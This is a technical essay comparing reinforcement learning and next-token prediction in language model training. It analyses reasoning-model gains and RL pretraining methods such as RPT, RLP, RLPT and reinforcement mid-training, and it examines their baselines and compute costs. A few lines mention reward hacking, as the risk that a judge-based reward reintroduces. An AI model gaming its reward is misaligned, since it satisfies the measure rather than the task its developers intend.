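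Epoch AI estimated that steepness from few models and calls its figures highly uncertain. They may be too low, because pretraining methods also improved from one GPT model to the next. The curve includes the gains from those improvements, which makes compute look more effective than it was. For Anthropic's Claude models, the central estimate was about 10, with a range of 1 to 100. That estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added.

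Even a rough factor of nine is impressive, since Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts. Ord puts each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 at about 100 times the pretraining compute, so on a logarithmic scale o1's gain is worth nearly half a GPT generation, at least on this test. Some of that gain may not have come from RL, because according to Epoch AI, OpenAI also fine-tuned o1 on reasoning traces, which is next-token prediction.

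The gains were broad but uneven. When Epoch AI compared pairs of models across its collection of benchmarks, about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others improved by more than five percentage points. Reasoning models were hardly better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Benchmarks tend to consist of closed questions with checkable answers, which are the tasks that suit RL best. The count therefore probably overstates how widely the gains extend to real work.

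### Whether OpenAI kept the same base model

Kourabi and Patel make a more direct argument. They claim, without naming a source, that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so its gains over those 18 months came from post-training and RL alone. If so, this was close to a controlled experiment, because the base model stayed the same while the later training changed.

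The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which draws on reporting by The Information, supports part of this account, as it also gives GPT-4o as the basis of o1 and o3. Epoch AI, however, considers it very possible that OpenAI built o3 on the later GPT-4.1. Pachocki's essay for OpenAI traces the idea of reasoning models to GPT-4's productive use of chain of thought, but this does not show that those models were built from GPT-4's weights.

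The claim of a shared base is least secure for the GPT-5 series, where it rests mainly on SemiAnalysis's assertion. OpenAI's perplexity scores are nearly flat up to GPT-5.2, which is consistent with a shared base but can't prove one. Separately trained models can also have similar scores, as Microsoft's MAI-2 Base and the base of GPT-5.6 Sol do. A shared base for o1 and o3 is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

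Even if the models were confirmed to share a base, that would not separate the effect of RL from that of further next-token training. Kourabi and Patel themselves report that OpenAI collects data from its training programmes and feeds it back into mid-training, which uses the next-token loss. Developers also save models' earlier attempts at tasks for the same purpose. A GPT-5 model could therefore have started from GPT-4o and then had a good deal more next-token training, partly on text that RL had helped to produce.

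RL may have been the main source of OpenAI's progress in this period partly because the company was having trouble with pretraining. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had intended a model called Orion to succeed GPT-4o, but released it as GPT-4.5 after its gains disappointed. Changes to pretraining that had helped smaller models did not help larger ones, and good web data was running out. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI has since solved those problems, and they expect faster progress from using pretraining and RL together.

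### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI will eventually learn mostly from its own interactions with the world, and that these will provide far more data than the human data used in today's systems. They predict that "incredible new capabilities will arise once the full potential of experiential learning is harnessed". The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* notes that Sutton won the Turing Award and that Silver, his former doctoral student, led RL research at DeepMind.

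Proponents of this view argue that imitation has limits. A model that learns from human text can become competent at most of what people do, but the text does not contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered yet. They also argue that in mathematics, programming and science, developers have used or will soon use up most of the data that could improve a strong model. Synthetic data from a fixed procedure would help only until the model outgrew it. The data needs to improve along with the model, which happens when it comes from the model's own attempts.

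Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. Its RL algorithm then generated 100 million more, a thousand times as many, by working with a program that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton also object to rewards based on people's opinions of an answer. A rater who judges a cake recipe by reading it will mark down a good idea they don't recognise as good, so the model cannot learn to do better than the rater's judgement. The two would base rewards on consequences instead, such as whether the person who ate the cake found it tasty. A fitness assistant's reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and a separate network would choose and weight such signals to suit the user's goal. The user's satisfaction would correct that network when it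 chose badly.

In their view, reasoning needs the same contact with the world. A model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by running experiments and revising their principles, which a model that only imitates current thinking cannot do.

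Silver and Sutton want to keep the breadth that models gained from pretraining on human text and combine it with RL's capacity for discovery. RL had already produced AlphaZero, which discovered new strategies in chess and Go, but agents of that kind never moved from games with exact rules to the open-ended problems of ordinary life. Silver and Sutton also suggest that an agent could learn a "world model" that predicts the consequences of its actions and use it for planning. Prediction would still have a role, but predicting human text in particular would become less important.

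The argument is weakest where it moves from AlphaProof to the fitness assistant. AlphaProof can run a proof checker millions of times and get an exact result each time. A user's health changes over months, for many reasons, and the assistant cannot go back and try different advice on the same person. Silver and Sutton show that many signals in the world could serve as rewards, but they don't show that a model could learn efficiently from signals this slow and noisy.

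### Training across thousands of environments

AI companies are pursuing a version of this idea that avoids most of the real world's delays. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described their main research bet in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. The companies, he wrote, hope that a model trained on millions of verifiable tasks, across thousands of environments, will acquire a general ability to solve problems, including the ability to work for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. Each environment combines a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a website or a software project with a missing feature, with a way to score the result.

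Optimists argue that although models need far more practice than people do, this matters less than how quickly a model learns within a single session, because a company spreads the one-time cost of training over billions of uses. They say that more RL has been improving learning within a session. If a model could keep six months of work in its context (the text it can read at once), they argue, it could learn a job as a new employee does, without any change to its weights.

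Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell environments for reinforcement learning. An environment that copies a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Programming tasks are easier to produce in bulk. One automated pipeline, SWE-rebench, started from 450,000 proposed changes to public software projects. It accepts a task only if at least one test fails before the change, all such tests pass after it, and no other test breaks. After this and other filters, 21,336 tasks remained, less than 5% of the starting number.

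Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports a similar shift at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Chetan Rane, who heads its products for agents and RL environments, said that more than half of its training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Rane sells these environments, so he has an interest in describing them as the future. The figure also covers only Scale AI's own business, and Kourabi and Patel report that several AI companies had mostly stopped hiring Scale AI after its deal with Meta. Developers don't get most of their pretraining text from such contractors, so the change may largely be from other kinds of post-training data to RL. Rane's admission that RL has "fundamental limitations" in carrying over to unfamiliar tasks deserves more weight, because it runs against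 his commercial interest.

Dwarkesh Patel doubts that the bet will succeed as it stands. He points out that models have improved more slowly at operating a computer than at programming, even though it is easy to check whether a model has ordered the right item. He thinks this is because a task must also be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. A developer can duplicate a software project a thousand times, whereas Amazon would block a thousand bots that tried its checkout. Copies of websites avoid this problem, but nobody can make such a copy of an election campaign or a new business, where the outcome takes months or years and happens only once.

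The bet therefore depends on whether skills from tasks that developers can simulate carry over to tasks that they can't. Dwarkesh Patel regards this as an open empirical question. He proposes that models learn from the real work they do in deployment, from which they currently retain nothing, rather than a return to pretraining. Silver and Sutton also want agents that keep learning throughout their use.

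### Longer reasoning or better training?

A reasoning model has had more training than its predecessor and also writes much more before it answers. OpenAI tested o1 at its highest setting for thinking time, so the comparison with GPT-4o reflects both differences. Ord has tried to separate them and concludes that most of the measured gain comes from the longer reasoning.

He uses Epoch AI's data on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with different limits on its reasoning, and likewise assumes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was its base. When he plots the reasoning model's score against the logarithm of the number of tokens it writes, the points lie close to a straight line, $g(n)$. The base model wrote $n_0$ tokens and scored $b$. The height of the line at $n_0$ estimates what the reasoning model would score with no more tokens than the base model used. If the longest reasoning takes $n_1$ tokens, the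 total gain splits into two parts:

$$g(n_1) - b = \underbrace{[\,g(n_0) - b\,]}_{\text{training}} + \underbrace{[\,g(n_1) - g(n_0)\,]}_{\text{longer reasoning}}$$

On three benchmarks, Ord's results in percentage points were as follows:

| Benchmark | Gain from training | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
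| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The last row probably exaggerates, since scores near zero can't follow a straight line. Even with a curve, though, Ord finds that training accounts for the smaller part of the gain.

Using the same models, Epoch AI had divided the gain about evenly between training and longer reasoning. It credited training with all of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain with extended thinking switched off. But in that mode the model still wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and Ord counts the effect of those extra tokens as longer reasoning. The two analyses also use different units. Epoch AI divided a multiple of compute, so an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each source, which need not correspond to equal numbers of percentage points.

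Defenders of RL can reply that the base model could not have made good use of the extra tokens. Ord's formula adds the training first and the tokens second. We could instead add the tokens first, by letting the base model write $n_1$ tokens before it has any RL. If its score hardly changes, then the whole gain, including all 34 points on MATH, appears only when RL is added. Neither order is more correct. Most of the gain requires both the training and the tokens, so any division of it between them is partly a matter of convention.

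OpenAI's results for o1 give some idea of how much extra tokens help a model without this training. When GPT-4o answered each question 64 times and its most common answer counted, its score rose from 9.3% to 13.4% on AIME and from 50.6% to 56.1% on GPQA Diamond. With a single attempt per question, o1 scored 74.4% on AIME and 77.3% on GPQA Diamond. Voting discards a correct answer that the model finds only occasionally, so GPT-4o might have done better with another method. Still, the comparison supports the reply, since generating more text left GPT-4o far below o1.

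The two factors worked together in R1-Zero's training. Its answers grew steadily longer under RL, although the reward did not favor longer answers. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length at step 8,200, accuracy and length both jumped. The model benefited immediately from the higher limit, as Ord would expect, but RL had already trained it to make use of the extra length.

Ord accepts that RL made long reasoning productive, and he suggests that this may be its most important legacy for language models. But he objects that long reasoning is expensive to use. He estimates that RL added something like 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, whereas reasoning that is 30 times as long makes every answer about 30 times as expensive. A user who can't afford the long reasoning gets only the smaller gain. He also thinks extra reasoning gives a model more time to solve a problem rather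 than making it more intelligent.

Later models make that last distinction less clear. By Ord's own measurement, o3 reached the same scores as o1 with about a third of the tokens, so a model with more RL also did better in the same amount of time. RL may not explain all of the improvement, since The Decoder reports that OpenAI also gave the model behind o3 direct access to web and code sources.

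## The proposal to use reinforcement learning during pretraining

Several research groups have looked for new rewards in the training text itself, rather than in the outside world as Silver and Sutton do. Tasks with checkable answers are scarce outside mathematics and programming, and someone has to write or collect them. Ordinary text is far more plentiful, and the correct next token is always known because it is already in the text. Rewarding a model for reasoning its way to that token could let developers start RL before post-training and use the web as a source of tasks. Li and colleagues at Tencent also want to use more compute to learn more from each text, because computing power for training grows exponentially while the supply of good text does not.

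Quiet-STaR (2024) was the forerunner of these proposals. It trained a model to write short rationales while reading ordinary text, and used RL to reinforce the rationales that made the following text more probable. Four methods from 2025 apply much the same idea and differ mainly in what they reward.

### Rewarding an exact match

In June 2025 Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), a group from Microsoft Research and two Chinese universities, proposed Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT). One of their illustrations uses a text that begins "Electric force grows with charge size". The trainer shows the model everything up to "charge", and the model writes a chain of thought about what might follow before it commits to an answer. It makes eight such attempts. Attempt $i$, with answer $y_i$, earns

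$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i \text{ matches the start of the true continuation and ends where a token ends} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An answer may be longer than one token, but a fragment such as "si" receives no reward. GRPO then updates the model as it would for a mathematics problem, without a KL penalty.

Many tokens are too predictable to be worth reasoning about, so a smaller model estimates how uncertain the next token is at each position, and the trainer drops the easy positions. Dong and colleagues took their text from OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems with solutions. They trained for 1,000 steps with 256 positions per step, for a total of about 256,000 positions and two million attempts.

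The researchers started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning from R1. On the easiest of three sets of test tokens, the model's first choice was correct 41.6% of the time when it predicted directly, but only 3.3% of the time when it had to reason first. Training with RPT raised its accuracy with reasoning to 45.1%. Most of that improvement only restored the accuracy the model had without reasoning. The net gain over direct prediction was three to four percentage points on each of the three sets.

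RPT's model matched the average accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model that predicted directly, but the comparison leaves out the computation used for reasoning. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, measured an average of 872 reasoning tokens per predicted token for RPT. Assuming two operations per parameter per token, RPT's model needs roughly 380 times as much computation per prediction as the larger model.

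RPT also helped on ordinary benchmarks. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. Dong and colleagues write that the RPT-trained model beats the 32-billion-parameter model on this test by about 22 points, but the lead in their results table is 14.6 points. Only the smaller, 14-billion-parameter model reasons before answering in that comparison, and with reasoning it already led by 12.4 points before RPT.

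### Rewarding a gain in probability

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, proposed a reward that does not require the model to commit to a token. Their group, mostly at NVIDIA, has the model write a thought $c$ and then checks how much more probable the true next token has become:

$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The last term comes from a slowly updated copy of the model, which predicts the same token without first writing a thought. The model writes its thought before it receives the token, so it cannot copy the token into the thought.

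Suppose the copy gives "size" a probability of 0.10, and the model gives it 0.25 after a thought. The reward is ln 0.25 − ln 0.10 = ln 2.5, or about 0.92. An exact-match reward would be 1 if the model then wrote "size" and 0 otherwise. If the model sampled tokens at these probabilities, it would get a reward of 1 in a quarter of its attempts with this thought. If "size" had a probability of only 0.10, all eight attempts in a group would fail 43% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from them. RLP can learn from thoughts that raise or lower the probability of the right word, even when no attempt would have produced it.

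In an example with four thoughts of differing quality, RLP subtracts the group's average reward from each thought's reward, as GRPO does. It then multiplies the result by $G/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the number of thoughts, instead of dividing by the standard deviation. This factor, here 4/3, corrects for including each thought in its own average.

| Probability of "size" after the thought | Reward | Advantage |
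|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.92 | +1.15 |
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.07 |
| 0.05 | −0.69 | −1.00 |

The copy's probability of 0.10 is the same in all four rewards, so subtracting the average removes it. If the copy had given "size" a probability of 0.20, every reward would be 0.69 lower, but the advantages would not change. If the code used by Hatamizadeh and colleagues follows their published algorithm, the copy has no effect on training, although they present it as a safeguard against reward hacking. They also report that one rate of updating the copy works best, but the differences between rates come to less than one point on the overall average and would in that case be noise.

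Because the reward is a logarithm, it depends on the ratio between the token's probabilities with and without the thought. A thought that raises a probability from 0.001 to 0.0025 receives the same reward of 0.92, although the model would still almost never guess the token. If a token already has a probability of 0.9 without a thought, no thought can receive more than ln(1/0.9), or 0.11. Easy tokens therefore produce little reward, so RLP does not need RPT's filter.

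Averaged over the tokens that could come next, the reward has a simple meaning:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_t}[\,r(c)\,] = \text{CE}(\text{without the thought}) - \text{CE}(\text{with the thought})$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss. RLP uses RL to reduce next-token loss, though whether that still counts as next-token prediction depends on how we define the objective. Pachocki conceded that writing out reasoning does not improve a model's prediction score, but RLP trains the reasoning to improve it. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that perplexity on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, fell from 5.83 to 4.48, and they attribute the drop to the thoughts. But they compare the model only with its own starting point, and further next-token training might also have lowered perplexity.

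### Rewarding a sentence with the right meaning

A single token is a small and somewhat arbitrary target. Li and colleagues, whose method is called RLPT, have the model predict a whole sentence. They divide a text into sentences $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$, and the model reasons about the sentences before $s_i$ and writes a prediction $\hat{s}_i$. A second language model then compares this prediction with the true text:

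$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{s}_i \text{ has the same meaning as the start of the true continuation} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The judge compares each prediction with several of the following sentences, because an early version that used only one sentence marked predictions wrong when they continued into the next one. In a variant of the task, the model also receives the sentence after the gap and fills in the middle. Training alternates between the two tasks.

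The researchers used text from Wikipedia, scientific papers and online discussions, and added selected question-and-answer data to improve mathematical reasoning. They first fine-tuned base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, because the models would not carry out the task without it. On Qwen3-4B-Base, RLPT then raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 31.3% to 39.4% and on AIME 2024 from 20.6% to 27.2%. RL on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards raised the same fine-tuned model's AIME accuracy to 27.6%, and using both methods raised it to 29.9%, so the gains from the two methods overlap considerably on this test. Because the RLPT text included mathematical questions and answers, the gain in mathematics doesn't show how much RL on ordinary prose would have achieved.

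Using a judge makes the reward less strict but brings back the risk of reward hacking, which Dong and colleagues wanted to minimize with their fixed rule.

All of these rewards also treat the author's continuation as the right one. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) criticises this as a proxy, because a mathematics problem has one definite answer while a text can continue in many valid ways. "Electric force grows with charge magnitude" would be just as true, but it earns nothing under RPT. The judge in RLPT would accept it as a paraphrase but reject a sensible sentence about distance. RLP handles this better than exact matching, because a thought can earn a reward by making "size" more likely while leaving "magnitude" likely too. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) describes another softer reward. The model writes a short continuation from a position where it is uncertain,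 and the reward measures how closely the network's internal vectors for that continuation resemble those for the true text.

### Combining reinforcement learning with the ordinary loss

RPT and RLP learn from only a few positions in a text and use the rest as context. Tian and colleagues argue that this wastes most of the text. Their method, reinforcement mid-training, applies RL to a small set of selected tokens and the ordinary next-token loss to all the others. The trainer minimizes

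$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{NTP}}(\theta)$$

with $\lambda$ = 0.1, where $J_{\text{RL}}$ is the RL objective and $L_{\text{NTP}}$ the next-token loss on the unselected tokens.

The reward combines a score for an exact match with a bonus for reasoning of the requested length. That length starts at 800 tokens and shrinks to 160 by the end of training. If the request is for 400 tokens, the bonus rises steadily until the reasoning reaches 400 tokens, then falls to zero at 800 and stays there. Training also begins mostly with easier tokens and moves on to harder ones. As a result, the model averaged 188 tokens of reasoning, about a fifth of what RPT used.

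Like Dong and colleagues, Tian and colleagues trained on OmniMATH text. Starting from the same model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, their method reached an average next-token accuracy of 46.9%, compared with 35.9% for RPT, a relative improvement of 31%. Their headline improvement of 65% comes from a comparison in which their method started from the stronger Qwen3-14B and RPT did not.

They also removed one component at a time. Without the next-token loss, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 33.8%, which is below RPT's score. With Qwen3-14B, it fell from 59.1% to 42.4%. In both cases, removing this loss reduced accuracy more than removing the length bonus or the easy-to-hard schedule, so the most useful component of this method for using RL earlier in training was ordinary next-token prediction. They didn't train a model on the same text with the next-token loss alone, so we can't tell how much RL added. Some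 of the gain could reflect greater familiarity with how OmniMATH's solutions are written.

### Starting models and baselines

Despite their names, most of these methods have rarely been used at the start of pretraining. Tian and colleagues point out that RPT is a form of mid-training, because its starting model could already follow instructions and reason. Their own starting models could too.

| Method | Reward | Starting model | Comparison with next-token training |
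|---|---|---|---|
| RPT | Exact match | 14 billion parameters, already trained to reason | Same text, but the comparison model lost most of its reasoning ability |
| RLPT | Same meaning, according to a judge | 3 to 8 billion parameters, pretrained and then fine-tuned on instructions | Main results compare it only with the fine-tuned model |
| RLP | Gain in log-probability | 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, pretrained | Same number of tokens, and in one test roughly equal compute |
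| Reinforcement mid-training | Exact match and length, with next-token loss on other tokens | 14 billion parameters, already trained to reason | No model trained on the same text with next-token loss alone |

The baseline in RPT's comparison with next-token training can mislead. Dong and colleagues continued to train R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on the same OmniMATH text with the next-token loss, and its score on a set of hard mathematics questions fell from 51.2% to 10.7%. The model trained with RPT scored 56.3%. The OmniMATH solutions are much terser than the long reasoning that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had learned to write, and training on them probably destroyed that habit. This is a good reason not to train a reasoning model on such text, but it is weak evidence about how RPT compares with next-token prediction in pretraining, where the model has no such habit to lose.

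A second group did not reproduce RPT's benefit for later training. Dong and colleagues found that after further RL on mathematics, the RPT model scored 58.3% and the original model scored 52.7%. Tian and colleagues, who also drew their questions from a collection called Skywork, got 48.5% for the RPT model and 51.0% for the original. They used more questions for both training and testing but capped answers at about 4,000 tokens instead of 32,000, which may explain part of the disagreement.

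However, RPT can help a model that has not learned to reason. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model's average mathematics score rose from 36.0% to 47.5%. RLP, trained on the same text, reached 49.6% with rewards for far fewer tokens. When both methods were trained on a different dataset with the same number of rewarded tokens, RPT hardly improved on the base model, while RLP reached 46.0%.

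### Whether equal compute removes the advantage

RLP has the most careful tests, but their result depends on the choice of baseline. In the main experiment, Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one billion tokens from a pretraining mixture, using either RLP or the next-token loss. They then gave all the models the same fine-tuning and RL. The table shows the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on MMLU.

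| Test | Base model | Next-token training | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.2 | 72.9 | 74.5 |
| MMLU | 50.1 | 42.0 | 56.1 |
| GSM8K after post-training | 78.2 | 78.7 | 80.5 |
| MMLU after post-training | 58.4 | 59.0 | 61.5 |

On GSM8K, next-token training produced nearly all of RLP's gain. RLP's large lead on MMLU arose partly because the baseline got worse, and post-training reversed that decline. In the end, RLP led by 1.8 points on GSM8K, 2.5 on MMLU and 2.6 on average across all the tests.

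This comparison gave both methods the same text, but RLP used far more computation on it. In a further test, Hatamizadeh and colleagues therefore trained with RLP on 170 million tokens and gave the next-token baseline 6 billion, about 35 times as many, to equalize the compute. RLP averaged 43.4% and the baseline 38.0%. (Elsewhere they give 35.6% for this baseline, but that figure belongs to a different run.)

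They argue that this match favours the baseline, since they counted each token of a thought as a training token, although writing one takes only a third of the operations. But RLP also trains on the thoughts it writes, so each token takes about $8N$ operations, compared with $6N$ in ordinary training. The run had 200 steps with 512 documents each and 16 thoughts per document, so the model wrote at most 3.4 billion tokens of thought, which would take about 27 billion × $N$ operations, compared with 36 billion × $N$ for the baseline. Processing each document again for every thought adds to RLP's total and could bring it level with the baseline or somewhat above. The budgets were therefore roughly equal, so this is still the best evidence that RL on ordinary text can be worth the compute it uses.

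The baseline may also have been weak because its learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, was at most 10⁻⁶. That rate is common in RL but very low for next-token training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) used a peak rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ to pretrain a model of similar size. Continued training usually needs a lower rate than training from scratch, but a 400-fold difference is large enough that the baseline may not have learned as much as it could from its 6 billion tokens.

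In another test, Hatamizadeh and colleagues took a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA model trained on 19.8 trillion tokens and applied RLP to it on 250 million more. They compared it with the version that had continued with the next-token loss to 20 trillion tokens. By their estimate, RLP uses 35 times as much compute per token, so the additional next-token training used more than 20 times as much compute in total as RLP. The RLP version still averaged 61.3%, compared with 42.8% for the other.

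After the same post-training, the scores were 68.1% and 65.3%, so the lead had shrunk from 18.5 points to less than 3. Much of what the model learned from RLP was evidently what models learn in post-training anyway, such as reasoning before answering and putting the answer in the expected form. This would also explain some very low scores for base models. An earlier version of the same model, trained on 4 trillion tokens, scored 11.6% on MMLU, although guessing among four options should give about 25%. RLP raised that version's average over all tests from 12.1% to 24.1%, but without a next-token baseline we can't say how much of the gain was new ability.

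### The price of a thought

Reasoning about every token would take far more compute than ordinary pretraining. RLP uses 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens for each token it rewards. At $8N$ operations per token of thought, that comes to as much as 262,000 × $N$ operations, or 44,000 times what ordinary pretraining uses to learn from one token. Applying RLP this way to every token of DeepSeek-V3-Base's corpus could take about 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, compared with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for the model's actual pretraining.

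Hatamizadeh and colleagues therefore reward only one randomly chosen token per document. This keeps the compute manageable but weakens the original motive for the method, which was that text supplies an enormous number of prediction tasks. The trainer has enough compute to use only a tiny fraction of them. RPT's whole run used about 256,000 positions, while DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on 14.8 trillion.

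Shorter thoughts would require less computation, but they did not work in RLP. With a limit of 64 tokens, the average score fell to 11.5%, below the base model's 34.0%. The score was 24.7% with 512 tokens, 38.9% with 1,024 and 42.2% with 2,048. Doubling the limit again made almost no difference. Reinforcement mid-training worked with under 200 tokens per thought, but it started from models that could already reason and shortened their thoughts gradually.

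*LoopRPT* (2026) applies reinforcement pretraining to looped models, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times before they predict a token. The repeated passes replace written reasoning, so a model can do extra computation without generating hundreds of tokens. If such a model learned as much from a few passes as RLP's model does from 2,000 tokens of reasoning, RL could cover far more of the pretraining text.

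### Starting earlier

Developers could also start RL earlier without changing its tasks. Bansal and colleagues pretrained a model with one billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They applied ordinary RL to these copies, using mathematics problems with checkable answers. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. After 10 billion tokens, RL alone did about as well as fine-tuning on worked solutions and then applying RL.

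These results show that RL can begin much earlier than developers usually start it. However, between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining, some runs failed to improve at all, depending on the random seed, and the figures above exclude those runs. On harder, competition-level problems, RL on the early copies was less effective than fine-tuning. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to the pretraining text fixed this, while making the model four times as large did not increase the gain from RL. The pretraining text thus largely determined how well early RL worked, and a fifth of the original text was already mathematics, far more than in a typical web corpus. Bansal and colleagues also trained every run until it stopped improving, so their experiments show how far early RL can go but don't test whether it is a good use of compute.

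*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) addresses the timing more directly, using chess. Researchers pretrained models of up to one billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning, and then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. The rate at which reward rose during RL increased roughly in proportion to the number of pretraining tokens. If language models behave the same way, early RL will work, but each unit of it will achieve less than it would later.

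Bansal and colleagues also trained with both objectives at once. At each step they computed one update from RL and another from the next-token loss on worked solutions, and applied the average. Compared with RL alone, this raised the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts but lowered its accuracy on a single attempt. Like reinforcement mid-training, this result suggests that the two objectives can complement each other.

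In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) at Meta trained a model from random weights. They divided each document into chunks of 128 tokens. For each chunk, they collected the original text, a version rewritten by an existing, fully trained model, and several attempts by the model in training. The existing model also judged these candidates for quality, safety and factual accuracy. They then trained the new model to make the best candidate more probable relative to the worst.

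When a 1.4-billion-parameter model was trained this way from random weights, a judge preferred its text at a rate 31.1 percentage points higher than with standard pretraining, and safety improved by 14.4% in relative terms. But a model with random weights writes gibberish, so at first the winning candidate is almost always the original text or the rewrite. Learning to imitate those is close to next-token prediction on better text. The model's own attempts begin to win only once it can write reasonably well.

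The judge also makes it harder to credit RL with the improvement. Tan and colleagues used a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters in some experiments and another with 120 billion in others, both much larger than the model in training. Both had already been pretrained on next-token prediction, and they passed some of what they had learned to the new model through their rewrites and judgements. The experiments show that a developer can use a strong model to improve the pretraining of the next one, but not that RL would work as well without a strong next-token predictor to supply the rewards.

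### An experiment that would settle it

The decisive test would be to train two large models from the same random weights, on the same text and with equal total compute. One would use the next-token loss throughout, with a properly tuned learning rate. The other would use part of its compute for RL on the text, and its total would have to include the compute used for discarded attempts and by any judge or rewriter. Both would then receive identical post-training, because most of RLP's lead disappeared at that stage.

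The experiment would also have to start RL at different points, because a model needs some ability before its thoughts are worth rewarding. It would have to repeat the comparison at several model sizes, too. Bansal and colleagues' main pretraining run used about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one eleven-thousandth of what DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3-Base. A lead of two or three points that grew with scale would give developers a strong reason to move RL into pretraining. If the lead shrank, they would do better to spend the compute on more next-token prediction and save RL for afterwards.

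## The view that the answer depends on what "the objective" means

RLP uses reinforcement learning to lower next-token loss, so both sides of the debate can cite it as support. People who identify an objective with the training algorithm will say that RL has moved into pretraining, while those who identify it with the quantity that training improves will say that little has changed. In May 2025, Pachocki questioned whether pretraining and RL should count as separate stages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models discover novel insights*, but his 2026 essay for OpenAI relies on keeping them apart.

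"The objective has stayed fixed" can mean at least four different things, and by 2026 the truth of one no longer implies the truth of the others.

| What has supposedly stayed fixed | Does it hold in 2026? | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Output format: the model chooses one token at a time | Yes, although helper networks now draft several tokens ahead | A leading model that fills in and revises whole passages in parallel, as diffusion language models do |
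| Pretraining loss: cross-entropy on the true next token | Yes, often with extra terms for later tokens | A leading model that learns mainly from a reward, or from some other loss, during pretraining |
| Compute: most of it goes to that loss | Probably for openly documented models, unconfirmed for the largest developers | RL and other post-training that use more FLOP than pretraining and mid-training together |
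| Finished model: it is best described as a predictor of text | Only in part | Behaviour that nobody could anticipate by asking which texts the model has learned to expect |

The claim about output format holds even when a system drafts several tokens at once. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi describes a small helper network that drafts seven tokens at a time. The main model checks the draft in a single pass and keeps only the tokens it accepts. This speeds up generation, but the main model's token-by-token probabilities still determine the output.

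In the same report, Xiaomi calls RL "the central training paradigm" for models that are to improve themselves, yet it first pretrained the larger of its two models on 30 trillion tokens. People who disagree about whether the objective has changed could both cite this model, because they can easily mean different things by "the objective".

### One formula for both kinds of training

The policy gradient resembles the next-token gradient closely enough that a trainer can run RL as next-token training on a temporary dataset. Suppose it has just sampled $G$ rollouts for a task $q$ and given each an advantage, $A_i = r_i - b$, with a fixed baseline $b$. It then computes a next-token loss in which each rollout has its own weight:

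$$L_w(\theta) = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_t \log p_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

The gradient of this loss is the negative of the policy gradient estimated from these $G$ rollouts. A small step that lowers $L_w$ therefore raises the expected reward $J$ on average. This holds only at the weights that generated the rollouts, so once the weights change, the trainer has to sample new rollouts or correct for the stale ones.

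Xiaomi writes its RL loss in just this form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \rho_{i,t}\, M_{i,t}\, A_i \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})\right]$$

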